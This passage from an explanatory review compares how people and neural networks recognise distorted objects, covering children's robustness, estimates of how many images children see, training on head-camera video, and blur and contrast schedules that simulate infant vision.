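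The networks still favoured shape overall, which they had not done on the original cue-conflict images. The plain black background may be one reason, since Tartaglini's team had found that removing background texture makes networks choose shape more often. Training ResNet-50 on restyled or blurred photographs changed its texture bias on these images by no more than three points.

Shading improved people's accuracy only on objects seen from unfamiliar angles, such as behind, where it rose from 85% to 94%. From familiar angles, people named 95% of objects with or without shading. The networks gained more from shading on familiar views (12 points) than on unfamiliar ones (8 points). Cutler and colleagues conclude that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure, whereas networks use it as another surface pattern. But people's accuracy on familiar views was already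 near the maximum without shading, which could explain part of the difference between people and networks.

The researchers then fine-tuned the ViT to name the shapes in the shaded images. Every shape appeared with every texture, so texture could not help predict the shape. They fine-tuned either all the weights or only the final layer, using either all views or only familiar ones. The table compares people with the two versions trained only on familiar views.

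| Observer | Familiar view, silhouette | Familiar view, shading | Unfamiliar view, silhouette | Unfamiliar view, shading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 95% | 85% | 94% |
| ViT, final layer adjusted | 85.6% | 97.8% | 77.9% | 92.4% |
| ViT, all weights adjusted | Over 97% | Over 97% | 97.2% | 99.3% |

Before fine-tuning, the ViT correctly identified the shape in 62% of the shaded images. Adjusting only the final layer raised this above 90%, so the network, first trained on 300 million images, already represented most of the necessary shape information but gave it too little weight. This version was also the most similar to people, since unfamiliar angles reduced its accuracy more when shading was absent. Unlike people's accuracy, though, its accuracy also depended on shading for familiar views. The accuracy of the version with all its weights adjusted hardly depended on shading, even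 for objects seen from behind.

Those high scores come from a lenient test. It included the training images, and even its unfamiliar views showed the same 100 models that the network had been trained on from other angles. The network could have learned these particular outlines and so had little need for shading. Cutler and colleagues take its success on silhouettes as evidence that shading is no more informative for unfamiliar views, and hence that people must be using shading to infer structure. That argument would be stronger if the network had succeeded on models that were new to it, as the students had to.

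## What children see, and how much

A person's training data is everything they have seen since birth. If people recognise distorted objects because they have seen so much, young children should do much worse than adults, since they have seen far less. Good performance by young children would make the amount of training data a poor explanation.

In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) tested the robustness of object recognition in 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults, who completed 23,474 trials in total. The researchers gave the same pictures to five networks whose training sets ranged from 1.28 million to 3.6 billion images.

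### Testing four-year-olds

The experiment adapted the laboratory test that uses 16 everyday categories. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds instead of 200, followed by a noise mask. The child then pointed to one of 16 icons on a printed sheet, with no time limit, and the experimenter entered the answer. To keep children interested, the team had each one play a spy, detective, scientist or safari guide in training who earned coins and stars. Children could stop after any block of 20 pictures.

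One group of children saw pictures in which salt-and-pepper noise replaced up to 35% of the pixels. A second group saw eidolon distortions, which push small regions of a picture out of place, and a third saw cue-conflict images. Three adults took part in each version of the experiment.

Accuracy rose with age, most of all between the 4–6 and 7–9 age groups. But the youngest children also made more mistakes on undistorted pictures, so Huber and colleagues calculated how much of its original accuracy each group kept:

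relative accuracy = accuracy on distorted pictures ÷ accuracy on undistorted pictures

By this measure, children aged 4 to 6 were about as robust to noise as adults and nearly as robust to eidolon distortions. They also had higher absolute accuracy on distorted pictures than both networks trained on ImageNet. Huber and colleagues conclude that robustness has largely developed by age five and grows little after nine.

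The youngest children's mistakes on clear pictures were concentrated in certain categories. They recognised only 36% of clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but did almost as well as adults on airplanes. This suggests that they had not yet learned some of the categories, not that they were generally worse at recognising objects.

Relative accuracy, like effective robustness, can overstate how robust a weak observer is. The youngest children in the noise experiment completed an average of only 63 of the 320 pictures, and those who found the task easy may have continued for longer. The team used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments, which may have favoured people over networks.

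### Shape bias and shared mistakes

Children relied on shape at every age. Shape bias was 0.88 at ages 4 to 6, 0.91 at 7 to 9, 0.94 at 10 to 12, 0.93 at 13 to 15 and 0.97 in adults. The two ImageNet-trained networks, VGG-19 and ResNeXt, scored 0.08 and 0.26. BiT-M, trained on 14 million images, reached 0.57, and SWSL, trained on 940 million, reached 0.56. The published figures for SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion, add up to 110%, but its shape bias is below 0.5 according to either figure.

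The children answered by pointing to icons similar to those in the original cue-conflict experiment, so Burgert's objection that such icons encourage shape answers applies here too. It does not apply to error consistency on the distorted pictures, which averaged 0.36 between people from different age groups and 0.13 between people and networks. Some pairs of observers had as few as 20 pictures in common, so individual values are very noisy, but the averages combine many pairs. Children therefore seem to fail on many of the same pictures as adults, while networks fail on different ones.

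### How many images has a child seen?

The study's preprint, *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022), sets out an estimate based on fixations, the short pauses between eye movements when people take in most visual information. The calculation for a five-year-old has three steps:

1. From studies of sleep, the team estimated that a child of this age has been awake for 99.41 million seconds.
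2. Children of this age fixate for about 390 milliseconds when they inspect pictures, or 2.56 fixations per second. Multiplying the two gives about 254 million fixations.
3. Successive fixations often land on nearly the same scene, so the team also divided the total by 3, 24 and 60.

The table shows the results in millions of images.

| Age group | Every fixation | Fixations ÷ 3 | Fixations ÷ 24 | Fixations ÷ 60 |
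|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | 254 | 85 | 10.6 | 4.2 |
| 7–9 | 405 | 135 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| 10–12 | 571 | 190 | 23.8 | 9.5 |
| 13–15 | 779 | 259 | 32.4 | 13.0 |
| Adults | 2,024 | 675 | 84.3 | 33.7 |

Counting one new image for every 3 fixations gives roughly one per second, and counting one for every 24 gives one every eight or nine seconds. Huber and colleagues describe the smallest estimate as one image per minute, but it counts one image for every 60 fixations, which take a five-year-old only about 23 seconds. One image per minute would give a total of about 1.7 million images, not much more than ImageNet contains.

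Networks' images can also be counted in two ways, as different pictures or as total showings (again in millions).

| Network | Different pictures | Total showings |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 1.28 | 95 |
| ResNeXt | 1.28 | 115 |
| BiT-M | 14 | 420 |
| SWSL | 940 | 978 |
| SWAG | 3,600 | 7,200 |

SWAG was about as accurate as 13- to 15-year-olds on moderately and heavily distorted pictures (64.2% compared with 65.9%). During training, it was shown images 7.2 billion times, more than nine times the number of fixations a teenager has made, even when every fixation counts as a new image. People evidently do not need billions of images to become this robust.

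It is less certain that children need fewer images than every network does. BiT-M was about as robust as a six- or seven-year-old. It was trained on 14 million different pictures, shown 420 million times in total. That total is only slightly more than the number of fixations a child that age has made, but several times the estimate based on one image per second. When fixations are divided by 24, the 14 million pictures fall between the estimates for the two youngest groups. ResNeXt was less robust than a five-year-old, but it had also been shown fewer than half as many images as the child had made fixations.

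Huber and colleagues found that SWSL was about as robust as BiT-M, although it had trained on 67 times as many different pictures. The two networks differed much less in the total number of pictures shown during training, counting repeats. The team therefore suggests that this total matters more than the number of different pictures, perhaps because augmentation alters a photograph each time it is shown. This conclusion is tentative because the study compared only five networks, which also differ in design and labels.

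### The same few objects, over and over

Counting distinct objects would give far smaller numbers for children, though Huber and colleagues do not count them. They cite head-camera research showing that toddlers see very few objects of a given category but see those few very often. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) examines eight object categories in head-camera recordings of infants' mealtimes and proposes that seeing the same objects repeatedly helps infants generalise from few examples. An infant may see the same cup thousands of times but few others. ImageNet, by contrast, has over a thousand photographs for a typical class, mostly of different objects.

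A few object categories also dominated the 868 hours of video from 31 young children that Yang, Sepuri and colleagues (2026) analyzed with an object detector in *Characterizing the visual representation of objects from the child's view*.

By this measure, even ImageNet is richer than what a young child sees. But children see the same objects repeatedly, from many angles, at many distances and in different light, which a single photograph cannot show.

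### Training networks on children's head-camera video

If what children see explains their robustness, a network trained on it should be unusually robust. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) used SAYCam, a set of videos from cameras worn by three children between the ages of 6 and 31 months. The 472 hours of video provided about 9 million frames at five per second.

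They trained transformers on these frames without labels, using DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. They used nine tests, and for most of them they fitted simple classifiers to the frozen networks. The tests included recognising objects and places, marking out objects, and classifying the 17 sets of perturbed pictures from the 2021 comparison. The table gives the average score as a percentage of what the same design scored when trained on all of ImageNet.

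| Training images | Average score |
|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 100% |
| One tenth of ImageNet | 69.7% |
| All three children, 472 hours | 70.2% |
| Child S, 194 hours | 69.7% |
| Child A, 141 hours | 66.5% |
| Child Y, 137 hours | 64.5% |
| Adults' head cameras, 200 hours | 65.6% |
| Short YouTube clips, 200 hours | 74.5% |
| None (untrained) | 18.6% |

Training on nine million frames of children's video worked about as well as training on 128,000 ImageNet photographs, probably because successive frames are so alike. The children's video had no clear advantage over the adults', since the uncertainty on each average is around seven points. The networks trained on a child's video were more sensitive to backgrounds than the one trained on all of ImageNet. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had the same weakness, so Orhan and Lake suggest that a network needs training images that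 show objects against many different backgrounds to learn to separate objects from backgrounds.

These averages combine robustness with eight other abilities, so they cannot show whether the children's video was better for distorted pictures than for ordinary ones. They show no overall advantage for the children's video.

More recent recordings have not closed the gap. Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024), in *The BabyView dataset*, collected 868 hours of sharper video from 31 families, with a camera that captures both the faces of adults and whatever the child is holding. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes it as the largest collection of its kind. Long and colleagues trained DINOv2 from scratch on different sets of images and fitted a classifier to each network using labelled ImageNet photographs:

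| Training images | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.6% |
| Adults' head cameras (Ego4D) | 54.4% |
| SAYCam | 52.5% |
| BabyView, 430 hours | 52.2% |
| SAYCam and BabyView, 430 hours | 53.3% |
| SAYCam and BabyView, 868 hours | 53.3% |
| None (untrained) | 1.4% |

Better cameras and more families made almost no difference, and neither did doubling the amount of BabyView video. Long and colleagues extended the trend from smaller subsets and estimated that DINOv2 would need more than 10 million hours of such video to match people on ImageNet, or over 2,000 years at 12 waking hours a day. That much video is about 7,000 times the largest amount they used, so the estimate shows that the current method learns slowly from this material, but the exact amount needed remains very uncertain.

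ImageNet is also a strange target for a model of a toddler, because toddlers cannot name most of its 1,000 classes. Long and colleagues point this out and call for tests that both young children and networks can take. Their own visual tests covered object recognition, depth and labelling regions in a picture, so they did not measure whether BabyView video makes networks robust to noise or blur.

### Varied rooms, light and materials

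Training on head-camera recordings changes everything about the training images at once. In *Improving generalization by mimicking the human visual diet*, Madan, Li and colleagues (2022) instead varied two features of human visual experience separately. People see the same objects under changing conditions, and they see them in their surroundings, whereas an ImageNet photograph is a single view that often shows little except the object.

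The team reconstructed 1,288 real rooms as computer models and rendered them with different lighting, surface materials and viewpoints. For each factor, they made five sets of images that had no conditions in common. For example, each material set used its own 50 materials. They trained a ResNet-18 on images from one to four of the sets and tested it on the fifth, keeping the total number of training images the same.

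| Change at test | Trained on one set | Trained on four sets |
|---|---|---|
| New lighting | 85% | 94% |
| New materials | 64% | 89% |
| New viewpoints | 63% | 73% |

Since the number of images stayed the same, the improvement came from variety. Experiments with altered photographs from another collection gave similar results, and accuracy on new materials rose from 36% to 96%. Ordinary augmentation, such as rotating pictures or changing their contrast, helped less than real variety, and restyling with AdaIN, the method behind Stylized-ImageNet, also helped less. The kind of variety mattered too, since training on varied lighting, for instance, improved accuracy on new materials much less than training on varied materials did.

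To test the effect of surroundings, Madan and colleagues built a network with two branches, one for the object and one for the whole scene. When they blurred the scene heavily but left the object sharp, accuracy fell from 98% to 94% on new lighting, from 94% to 83% on new materials, and from 83% to 76% on new viewpoints.

They also report that adding a scene branch to ResNet-18 raised accuracy on new materials from 64% to 83%, with both versions trained on four sets. But elsewhere they give 64% as the accuracy after training on one set, and 89% after training on four. If the table uses the wrong baseline, the scene branch did not help ResNet-18 on new materials. The blurring experiment is therefore better evidence that surroundings matter.

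Finally, the team trained networks from scratch on the rendered rooms and tested them on photographs of real rooms. The two-branch network scored 69%, compared with 51% for the best method trained without the human-like diet. The renderings reconstructed rooms from the same collection as the photographs, which probably made the task easier than recognising furniture in an unfamiliar house.

These results support the idea that a modest number of varied images can replace a larger number of similar ones. They do not show that children's robustness to noise arises this way, because none of the tests used noise or blurred the object itself. Assigning materials to objects at random also only loosely resembles what a child sees, since a child's wooden table stays wooden. It is more like Stylized-ImageNet, which also makes surface appearance useless for naming the object.

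### Choosing categories that matter to people

EcoSet, which Gokce and Schrimpf used alongside ImageNet, changes the categories rather than the conditions. Orhan and Lake write that its creators chose categories whose names refer to concrete things and are common in everyday language. The creators, Mehrer and colleagues, said in 2021 that it produces better models of human vision.

The choice of categories may matter less than that suggests. In Gokce and Schrimpf's study, one curve fit the scores of networks trained on either collection. EcoSet also consists of ordinary photographs, so it resembles human experience in what it shows but not in how often a person sees each thing, from where, or for how long.

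### Comparing training sets with brain responses

In *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) tested whether training on more varied images makes a network's representations more like those in the brain. They trained versions of AlexNet without labels on six sets of images: ImageNet, another collection of object photographs, scenes, faces, a mixture of all three kinds, and the same mixture with three times as many images. They then used brain scans of people looking at pictures of objects to compare how each network and the human visual system grouped those pictures.

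The training set made little difference to how well the networks matched brain responses. On average, the correlation with brain responses differed from that of the ImageNet-trained network by less than 0.044. Only the network trained on faces did clearly worse, and only on one of the two sets of test pictures. A separate network trained on SAYCam also failed to explain the brain responses that the other networks had left unexplained.

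This is evidence that many kinds of natural image can teach a network the features that such comparisons detect. It is only weak evidence that the choice of training images doesn't matter for recognition, because the comparisons may miss important differences. For everyday objects, the networks explained only about a third of the explainable variation in the most advanced visual region studied, and Konkle and Alvarez suspect that the missing part concerns shape. The texture-scrambling experiments suggested that texture-like features may account for much of the match the networks did achieve. Gokce and Schrimpf did find that training on photographs of places gave lower scores than training on photographs of objects.

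### Other explanations for children's robustness

Evolution may have given the visual system a structure that learns efficiently. Huber and colleagues argue that natural selection would favour this, since an animal must recognise food and predators in rain or darkness long before it could see billions of examples. Robustness appears early, which fits their argument but does not establish it, because the youngest children in the study were four and had already made about 200 million fixations. Huber and colleagues also cite research finding that children begin to recognise objects by their simplified global shape during the first two years, which could reflect learning or maturation. Orhan and Lake's general-purpose networks learned broad categories and the rough location of objects without built-in knowledge of objects, although they separated objects from their backgrounds poorly.

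Children also move around objects, see depth with two eyes and touch what they see. Huber and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which networks trained on both vision and touch became less sensitive to changes in viewpoint than networks trained on vision alone. A single head camera records neither touch nor two-eyed depth. BabyView also records the child's head movements, but the networks trained on it learned only from the images.

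Active looking has more direct support. *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views* (Tsutsui and Crandall, 2021) recorded children and their parents playing with 24 toys. The children's views of the toys were more varied than their parents', and training on images with similar variety helped classifiers generalise. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) used eye-tracking data from 38 toddlers and their caregivers to build training sets that followed toddlers' gaze, adults' gaze, random eye movements or none. It concluded that toddlers' gaze helps a network learn about objects. However, good views of a toy would explain rapid learning of new objects more easily than resistance to salt-and-pepper noise.

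Huber and colleagues also suggest that children create extra training images when they imagine or dream. In a computer model they cite, a simulated sleep phase that recombined stored images made the network more robust. If people do something similar, counting fixations underestimates how many images they learn from, and the difference between children and networks is smaller than it appears.

The least tested possibility is that children learn from the continuity of what they see. When a cup turns or passes behind a jug, the smooth change shows that the views belong to one object. DINO and DINOv2 discard this information because they treat video frames as separate photographs, and the SAYCam network in Konkle and Alvarez's comparison used only a few neighbouring frames at a time. The poor results from head-camera video may therefore be due more to these training methods than to children's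 experience. To measure how much continuity contributes to recognising distorted pictures, researchers could use a training method that can learn from frame order, and train one network on the recordings in their original order and another on the same frames shuffled.

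## Training in the order in which human sight develops

Newborns see a blurred, faint and almost colourless world, and their perception of detail, contrast and colour takes months or years to reach adult levels. Networks normally train on clear colour photographs throughout. Several groups have tested whether it helps to start training with degraded images and gradually restore their quality. This changes the quality and order of the images but not their number or subjects, so a larger training set cannot explain any improvement.

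### Training on blurred photographs

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, and σ, measured in pixels, controls how far the average reaches. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) describes a schedule for small pictures. The network goes through its training set 13 times with σ at 2, 27 times with σ at 1, and 160 times with no blur, so only a fifth of the training uses blurred pictures. A conference abstract, *Training with degraded data for debiased representation in neural networks*, reports a schedule that also varies colour. Networks that started with grey, blurred pictures relied less on features that just happened to accompany the right answer during training.

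It is less clear that the order matters. *Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence* (2021) gradually reduced the blur while networks learned to recognise either faces or objects, and reported core differences between the two tasks. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* compared several ways of combining blurred and sharp pictures. Mixing the two throughout training produced the network that was most human-like and most robust to a range of blur, while going from blurred to sharp helped little. Blur training improved the recognition of global shape little or not at all.

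Adults also see blur, because only the centre of gaze is sharp and objects nearer or farther than the one they are looking at are often out of focus. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, therefore mixed blurred and clear pictures without any developmental order. They trained eight convolutional networks in three ways: on clear pictures, on mostly clear pictures with some blur, and on a "strong-blur" mixture in which σ was 0 (no blur), 1, 2, 4 or 8 equally often.

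Weak blur raised shape bias slightly, and strong blur raised it much more, though not to the human level. Strong blur also shifted the networks' strongest responses toward coarser patterns. On an extended ImageNet-C with 19 types of degradation, blur training improved accuracy on most of them, including types of noise absent from training.

Strong-blur networks predicted the responses of neurons in the first two visual areas of macaques, V1 and V2, better than standard networks did, but they were no better in two later areas. For human brain scans, they were also better in later areas when Jang and Tong combined clear and degraded pictures.

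### Simulating 25 years of visual development

*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2026) describes a training schedule called the developmental visual diet (DVD), which alters contrast and colour as well as blur. The team collected measurements of people's sharpness of vision, contrast sensitivity and colour sensitivity from birth to age 25, and fitted a smooth curve to each. Each pass through the training set represents an age, and a program alters the pictures to match the curves at that age. The tests use ordinary pictures.

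For sharpness, the program blurs each picture by an amount that depends on visual acuity:

σ = 4 × (20/600) × picture width ÷ (100 × acuity)

Acuity is written as a fraction. Someone with 20/600 vision has to stand 20 feet from an object to see what a person with normal 20/20 vision can see from 600 feet. For a picture 224 pixels wide, 20/600 vision corresponds to a blur with a σ of about 9 pixels, and 20/20 vision to a hardly visible blur with a σ of about 0.3 pixels.

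For colour, the program blends a greyscale copy with the original:

picture = (1 − colour sensitivity) × greyscale copy + colour sensitivity × original

Colour sensitivity rises from 0 in a newborn, who gets a grey picture, to 1 in an adult.

Contrast takes more work. Any picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad bands of light and dark to very fine ripples. The program calculates the strength of each pattern, known as its power, and deletes every pattern below a threshold:

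threshold = greatest power in the picture × β × (1 − contrast sensitivity) ÷ (age ÷ λ, or 1 if that is larger)

Contrast sensitivity runs from 0 to 1, β sets how much a newborn misses, and λ is an age in months after which the threshold falls faster. If β is 0.0001 and contrast sensitivity is 0, the program deletes every pattern with less than a ten-thousandth of the power of the strongest one. In photographs, fine patterns are generally much weaker than coarse ones, so this step removes much of the fine texture along with faint coarse patterns.

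The main experiments used three versions of the schedule, all with 300 passes through the training set:

| Version | Months of age per pass | Passes needed to reach age 25 | β | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD-S, which favours shape | 1 | 300 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| DVD-B, a balance | 2 | 150 | 0.0001 | 150 |
| DVD-P, which favours accuracy | 4 | 75 | 0.0004 | 50 |

DVD-P starts with the most severe loss of contrast but leaves it behind soonest.

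### Shape bias and accuracy

The main networks were ResNet-50s trained on ecoset, the collection of everyday categories. The baseline, trained on ordinary pictures, had a shape bias of 0.34 and classified 62.99% of new ecoset pictures correctly. DVD-P improved on both, with a shape bias of 0.70 and an accuracy of 65.03%. DVD-S reached a shape bias of 0.90 but lost accuracy. *Getting into Shape*, an earlier conference abstract (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025), reports an accuracy loss of 4.3% and a shape bias of 0.81 for DVD-B.

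DVD-P is the more interesting result, because higher shape bias has often come with lower accuracy, as in Hermann's experiments.

Unlike standard ImageNet training, the baseline's training already included some random blur and greyscale and avoided very small crops, much like the changes that raised shape bias for Hermann's team. That may be why the baseline scored higher than the usual ResNet-50's 0.22. DVD therefore improved on a fairly strong baseline. A control without the random blur gave similar results.

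The size of the improvement is less certain, since the 2025 abstract reports a shape bias of 45% for the same kind of baseline. The difference may partly come from how the score is calculated. The abstract describes it as a proportion of images, while the full study takes the median of 16 scores, one for each category. A median ignores how extreme the best and worst categories are, so it can differ from the usual ratio.

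The team also chose the settings for both accuracy and shape bias, using a smaller version of ecoset. Because shape bias was one of the criteria, a high shape bias is weaker evidence of human-like vision than success on tests not used to choose the settings.

Lu and colleagues describe the result as "the strongest reported reliance on shape information to date". This is not correct for shape bias, because all three image generators that Jaini's team tested had already scored higher than DVD-S, at 0.92 to 0.99. DVD-S is slightly ahead of the 22-billion-parameter transformer (0.87). *Getting into Shape* also makes a narrower claim that fits the published scores better, that the DVD networks exceed conventional vision models trained on natural images. Even there, a lead of 0.03 means little because the two scores may have been averaged differently.

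DVD stands out because it needed few images. Its training set, Ecoset, has 1.5 million, compared with about 4 billion for the large transformer. The baseline was trained on the same images for the same number of passes, so neither more images nor more passes can explain the rise from 0.34 to 0.90.

The effect appeared with more than one network and training set. The team tried the schedule on nine network designs, including two transformers, and on three training sets of 0.28 million to 1.5 million pictures. The schedule also raised shape bias in networks trained without labels, although each of those results comes from a single training run.

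### Which of the three changes matters?

To separate the effects of the three changes, the team trained networks with every combination, using the DVD-B schedule. Changing contrast alone produced a shape bias of 0.73, while changing sharpness alone produced 0.41, not far above the baseline.

This is surprising because most earlier work had treated blur as the important part of infant vision. Lu and colleagues explain it by distinguishing how fine a pattern is from how strong it is. Blur removes all fine patterns and keeps all coarse ones, including faint ones that carry little more than uniform texture. The contrast step keeps strong patterns, and strong coarse patterns carry most of an object's overall structure.

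The result may have a simpler explanation. Contrast sensitivity matures more slowly than acuity, so the contrast-only network trained on degraded pictures for longer. Its pictures may also have lost more texture overall. A fair comparison would remove the same amount of information from both networks' pictures for the same number of passes, and this one matched neither. This explanation would also help to reconcile the result with Jang and Tong's finding that blur alone made their networks much more shape-biased. They kept blurring most of the pictures until the end of training, whereas in DVD the heavy blur fades early.

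Each combination was trained only once, so smaller differences between them may be due to chance, though the gap between 0.73 and 0.41 is probably too large for that. The abrupt cut-off in the contrast step leaves visible artefacts, so the team checked whether the result depended on it. Gentler versions gave similar shape bias, again with one run each.

### Shuffling the ages

DVD changes both how the training pictures look and their order. If DVD's effects came from the degraded pictures alone, it would be just another form of augmentation, like adding noise or restyling. To test this, the team trained DVD-B networks with the ages shuffled, so that pictures simulating newborn, childhood and adult vision appeared in random order.

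The networks trained in chronological order had a higher shape bias from a simulated age of 20 months on, averaged over three runs. In the middle and later parts of training, they gave more shape answers as well as fewer texture answers, so the higher bias did not come only from the drop in texture answers.

So the order of the pictures matters, not only the presence of degraded ones, but the control doesn't show which part of the order is responsible. A chronological network starts with poor pictures and finishes with clear ones, while a shuffled network is presumably still trained on poor pictures until late in the schedule. It would help to train another network on shuffled degraded pictures first and then on clear ones for a long period. If that network did as well as one trained with DVD, gradual improvement would be unnecessary.

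This finding seems to conflict with *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, in which training order brought little benefit. But that study varied only blur, which on its own contributed little to shape bias in DVD. Both results could be right if order matters mainly for contrast.

DVD-B's strong shape bias appeared by 20 months and lasted to the end of training, through many passes of nearly clear pictures. By contrast, a network trained on restyled pictures had fallen back almost to its original shape bias after a final round of ordinary photographs. Lu and colleagues note that children also prefer shape by about the age of two. This match should not carry much weight, because the 20-month figure depends on the team's choice to count each pass as two months. If they had counted four months per pass, the same shape bias would have appeared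 by 40 months.

### Noise, weather and adversarial attacks

The team tested DVD-B and the baseline on 16 kinds of degradation at five strengths, averaging three runs of each. At high strengths, DVD-B was about twice as accurate as the baseline on noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on problems such as pixelation or missing pixels. These ratios can look large when the baseline has very low accuracy, but the advantage was consistent.

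The blur results are the least surprising, since DVD training includes blur. As Gaussian blur increased, DVD-B's accuracy on objects and faces fell about as fast as that of 20 people in an earlier experiment, while the baseline's fell much faster. That comparison used one trained network of each kind. Noise and weather are better tests of generalisation because the schedule contains neither. Among networks trained with only one of the three changes, contrast again helped most. Sharpness and colour helped with some kinds of blur and with JPEG compression, but hardly at all with noise or weather. The network trained with all three was the most robust.

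The simplest adversarial attack the team tested uses the network's weights to shift every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. A stronger attack repeats this in smaller steps. At the highest setting, the baseline's accuracy was 17% under the simple attack and 11% under the repeated one, while DVD-B's was 40% and 39%.

These attacks were very weak, however. The largest shift was 0.001, which, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, is about a quarter of a step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. One of the team's comparison networks had trained against shifts about 16 times as large. The results show that DVD-B is less fragile than an ordinary network, but they are little evidence of how it would do against the attacks that specialists normally use.

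Networks given adversarial training did well against attacks of the type they had trained on, and they did better than DVD-B on JPEG-compressed pictures. DVD-B did better under several kinds of random noise, and was about twice as accurate when random pixels turned black or white at the highest strength. Adversarial training took 4.62 times as much computing time because it requires computing a new attack on each training picture.

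### Shapes hidden in scenes

A network could do well on cue-conflict images by detecting a few contours, so the team added a test called IllusionBench. It contains 6,874 pictures of scenes, such as a forest, an ocean or a medieval village, whose contents form one of 16 shapes. For example, trees and clearings might form a cat. The network gives each picture one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and shape recall is the percentage of pictures whose label belongs to the hidden shape's category.

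| Model | Shape recall |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.71% |
| GPT-4o | 15.17% |
| DVD-trained network | 36.21% |

This is stronger evidence than the cue-conflict score that the training changed how the network uses shape. Networks trained on restyled photographs had a high shape bias but did badly on the hidden shapes. When the team mapped the networks' internal representations, the DVD networks grouped pictures by hidden shape, while the others mostly grouped them by scene.

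The comparison with GPT-4o is not entirely fair, because the model was prompted to act as an ImageNet classifier and choose one label, with no mention of hidden shapes. A model that detected both the forest and the cat could reasonably have answered with something from the forest. Low shape recall therefore shows a preference for the scene, and asking directly for the hidden shape might give a very different score. GPT-4o is also no longer a good guide to what the best vision-language models can do.

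The hidden shapes probably consist mainly of large areas of light and dark, the kind of information that DVD leaves in the early training pictures. A network could use those areas without encoding exactly how an animal's parts fit together. The visual anagrams of Doshi's team test for that directly, and several methods of raising shape bias had failed on them, but Lu and colleagues did not use them. They also did not measure error consistency, so it is unknown whether the DVD networks fail on the same pictures as people do.

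### Developmental training on video

Infants see a continuous stream, not separate photographs. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained networks without labels on videos of objects and simulated three features of infant vision: colour that gradually appears, blur that gradually clears, and frames that follow one another in time. All versions were more robust than networks with standard training.

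Cai and colleagues then used this training as a first stage, followed by standard training that still kept the continuity between frames. They report that networks trained this way, on videos of objects or on infants' head-camera recordings, recognised objects and judged depth better than standard ones, even on kinds of pictures absent from the training videos. This is encouraging because earlier studies, which treated head-camera frames as separate photographs, had poor results. But the two-stage method combines continuity with changes in blur and colour, so its success cannot be credited to continuity alone.

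The study supports the general idea behind DVD but does not replicate DVD itself. It used different training material and a different learning method, and its schedule had no separate stage for contrast, which was the most important part of DVD.

### Degraded pictures without a childhood

If people become robust because of what they see as adults, a network should not need training that simulates infant vision. *Ecological Vision Hypothesis*, a 2026 review by Jang, proposes that people become robust by frequently encountering difficult viewing conditions, and that the blur in everyday vision makes them more sensitive to global shape and less reliant on local texture.

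Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026) compared several kinds of degradation directly in a conference abstract, *Better Models Through Worse Images*. Twenty people in each condition watched 800 pictures emerge from extreme blur or noise, and the researchers recorded the point at which each person named the right category. They also trained AlexNet and VGG-19 networks on the same 16 categories, using either ordinary pictures or pictures with blur, one of two kinds of noise, or simulated snow, fog and rain. They then measured how much blur or noise each network could tolerate.

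Blur training had the broadest benefit, improving tolerance of both blur and noise. Noise training greatly improved tolerance of noise and slightly improved tolerance of blur. Weather training helped much less. This seems to count against the idea that people become robust by seeing rain and snow, but the weather effects were also milder than the noise. Networks that Parde and colleagues trained on milder noise did about as badly as those trained on weather. The strength of the degradation may therefore matter more than how natural it is.

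All the networks trained on degraded pictures had thresholds that correlated better with people's than the standard networks' did. The noise-trained networks came closest to having difficulty with the same things as people, even though blur training had improved robustness to more conditions.

None of these networks trained in a developmental order, so networks can get much of the benefit of poor images without it. Researchers could measure how much the order adds by giving Parde's threshold test to the chronological and shuffled DVD networks, which trained on equally poor pictures.
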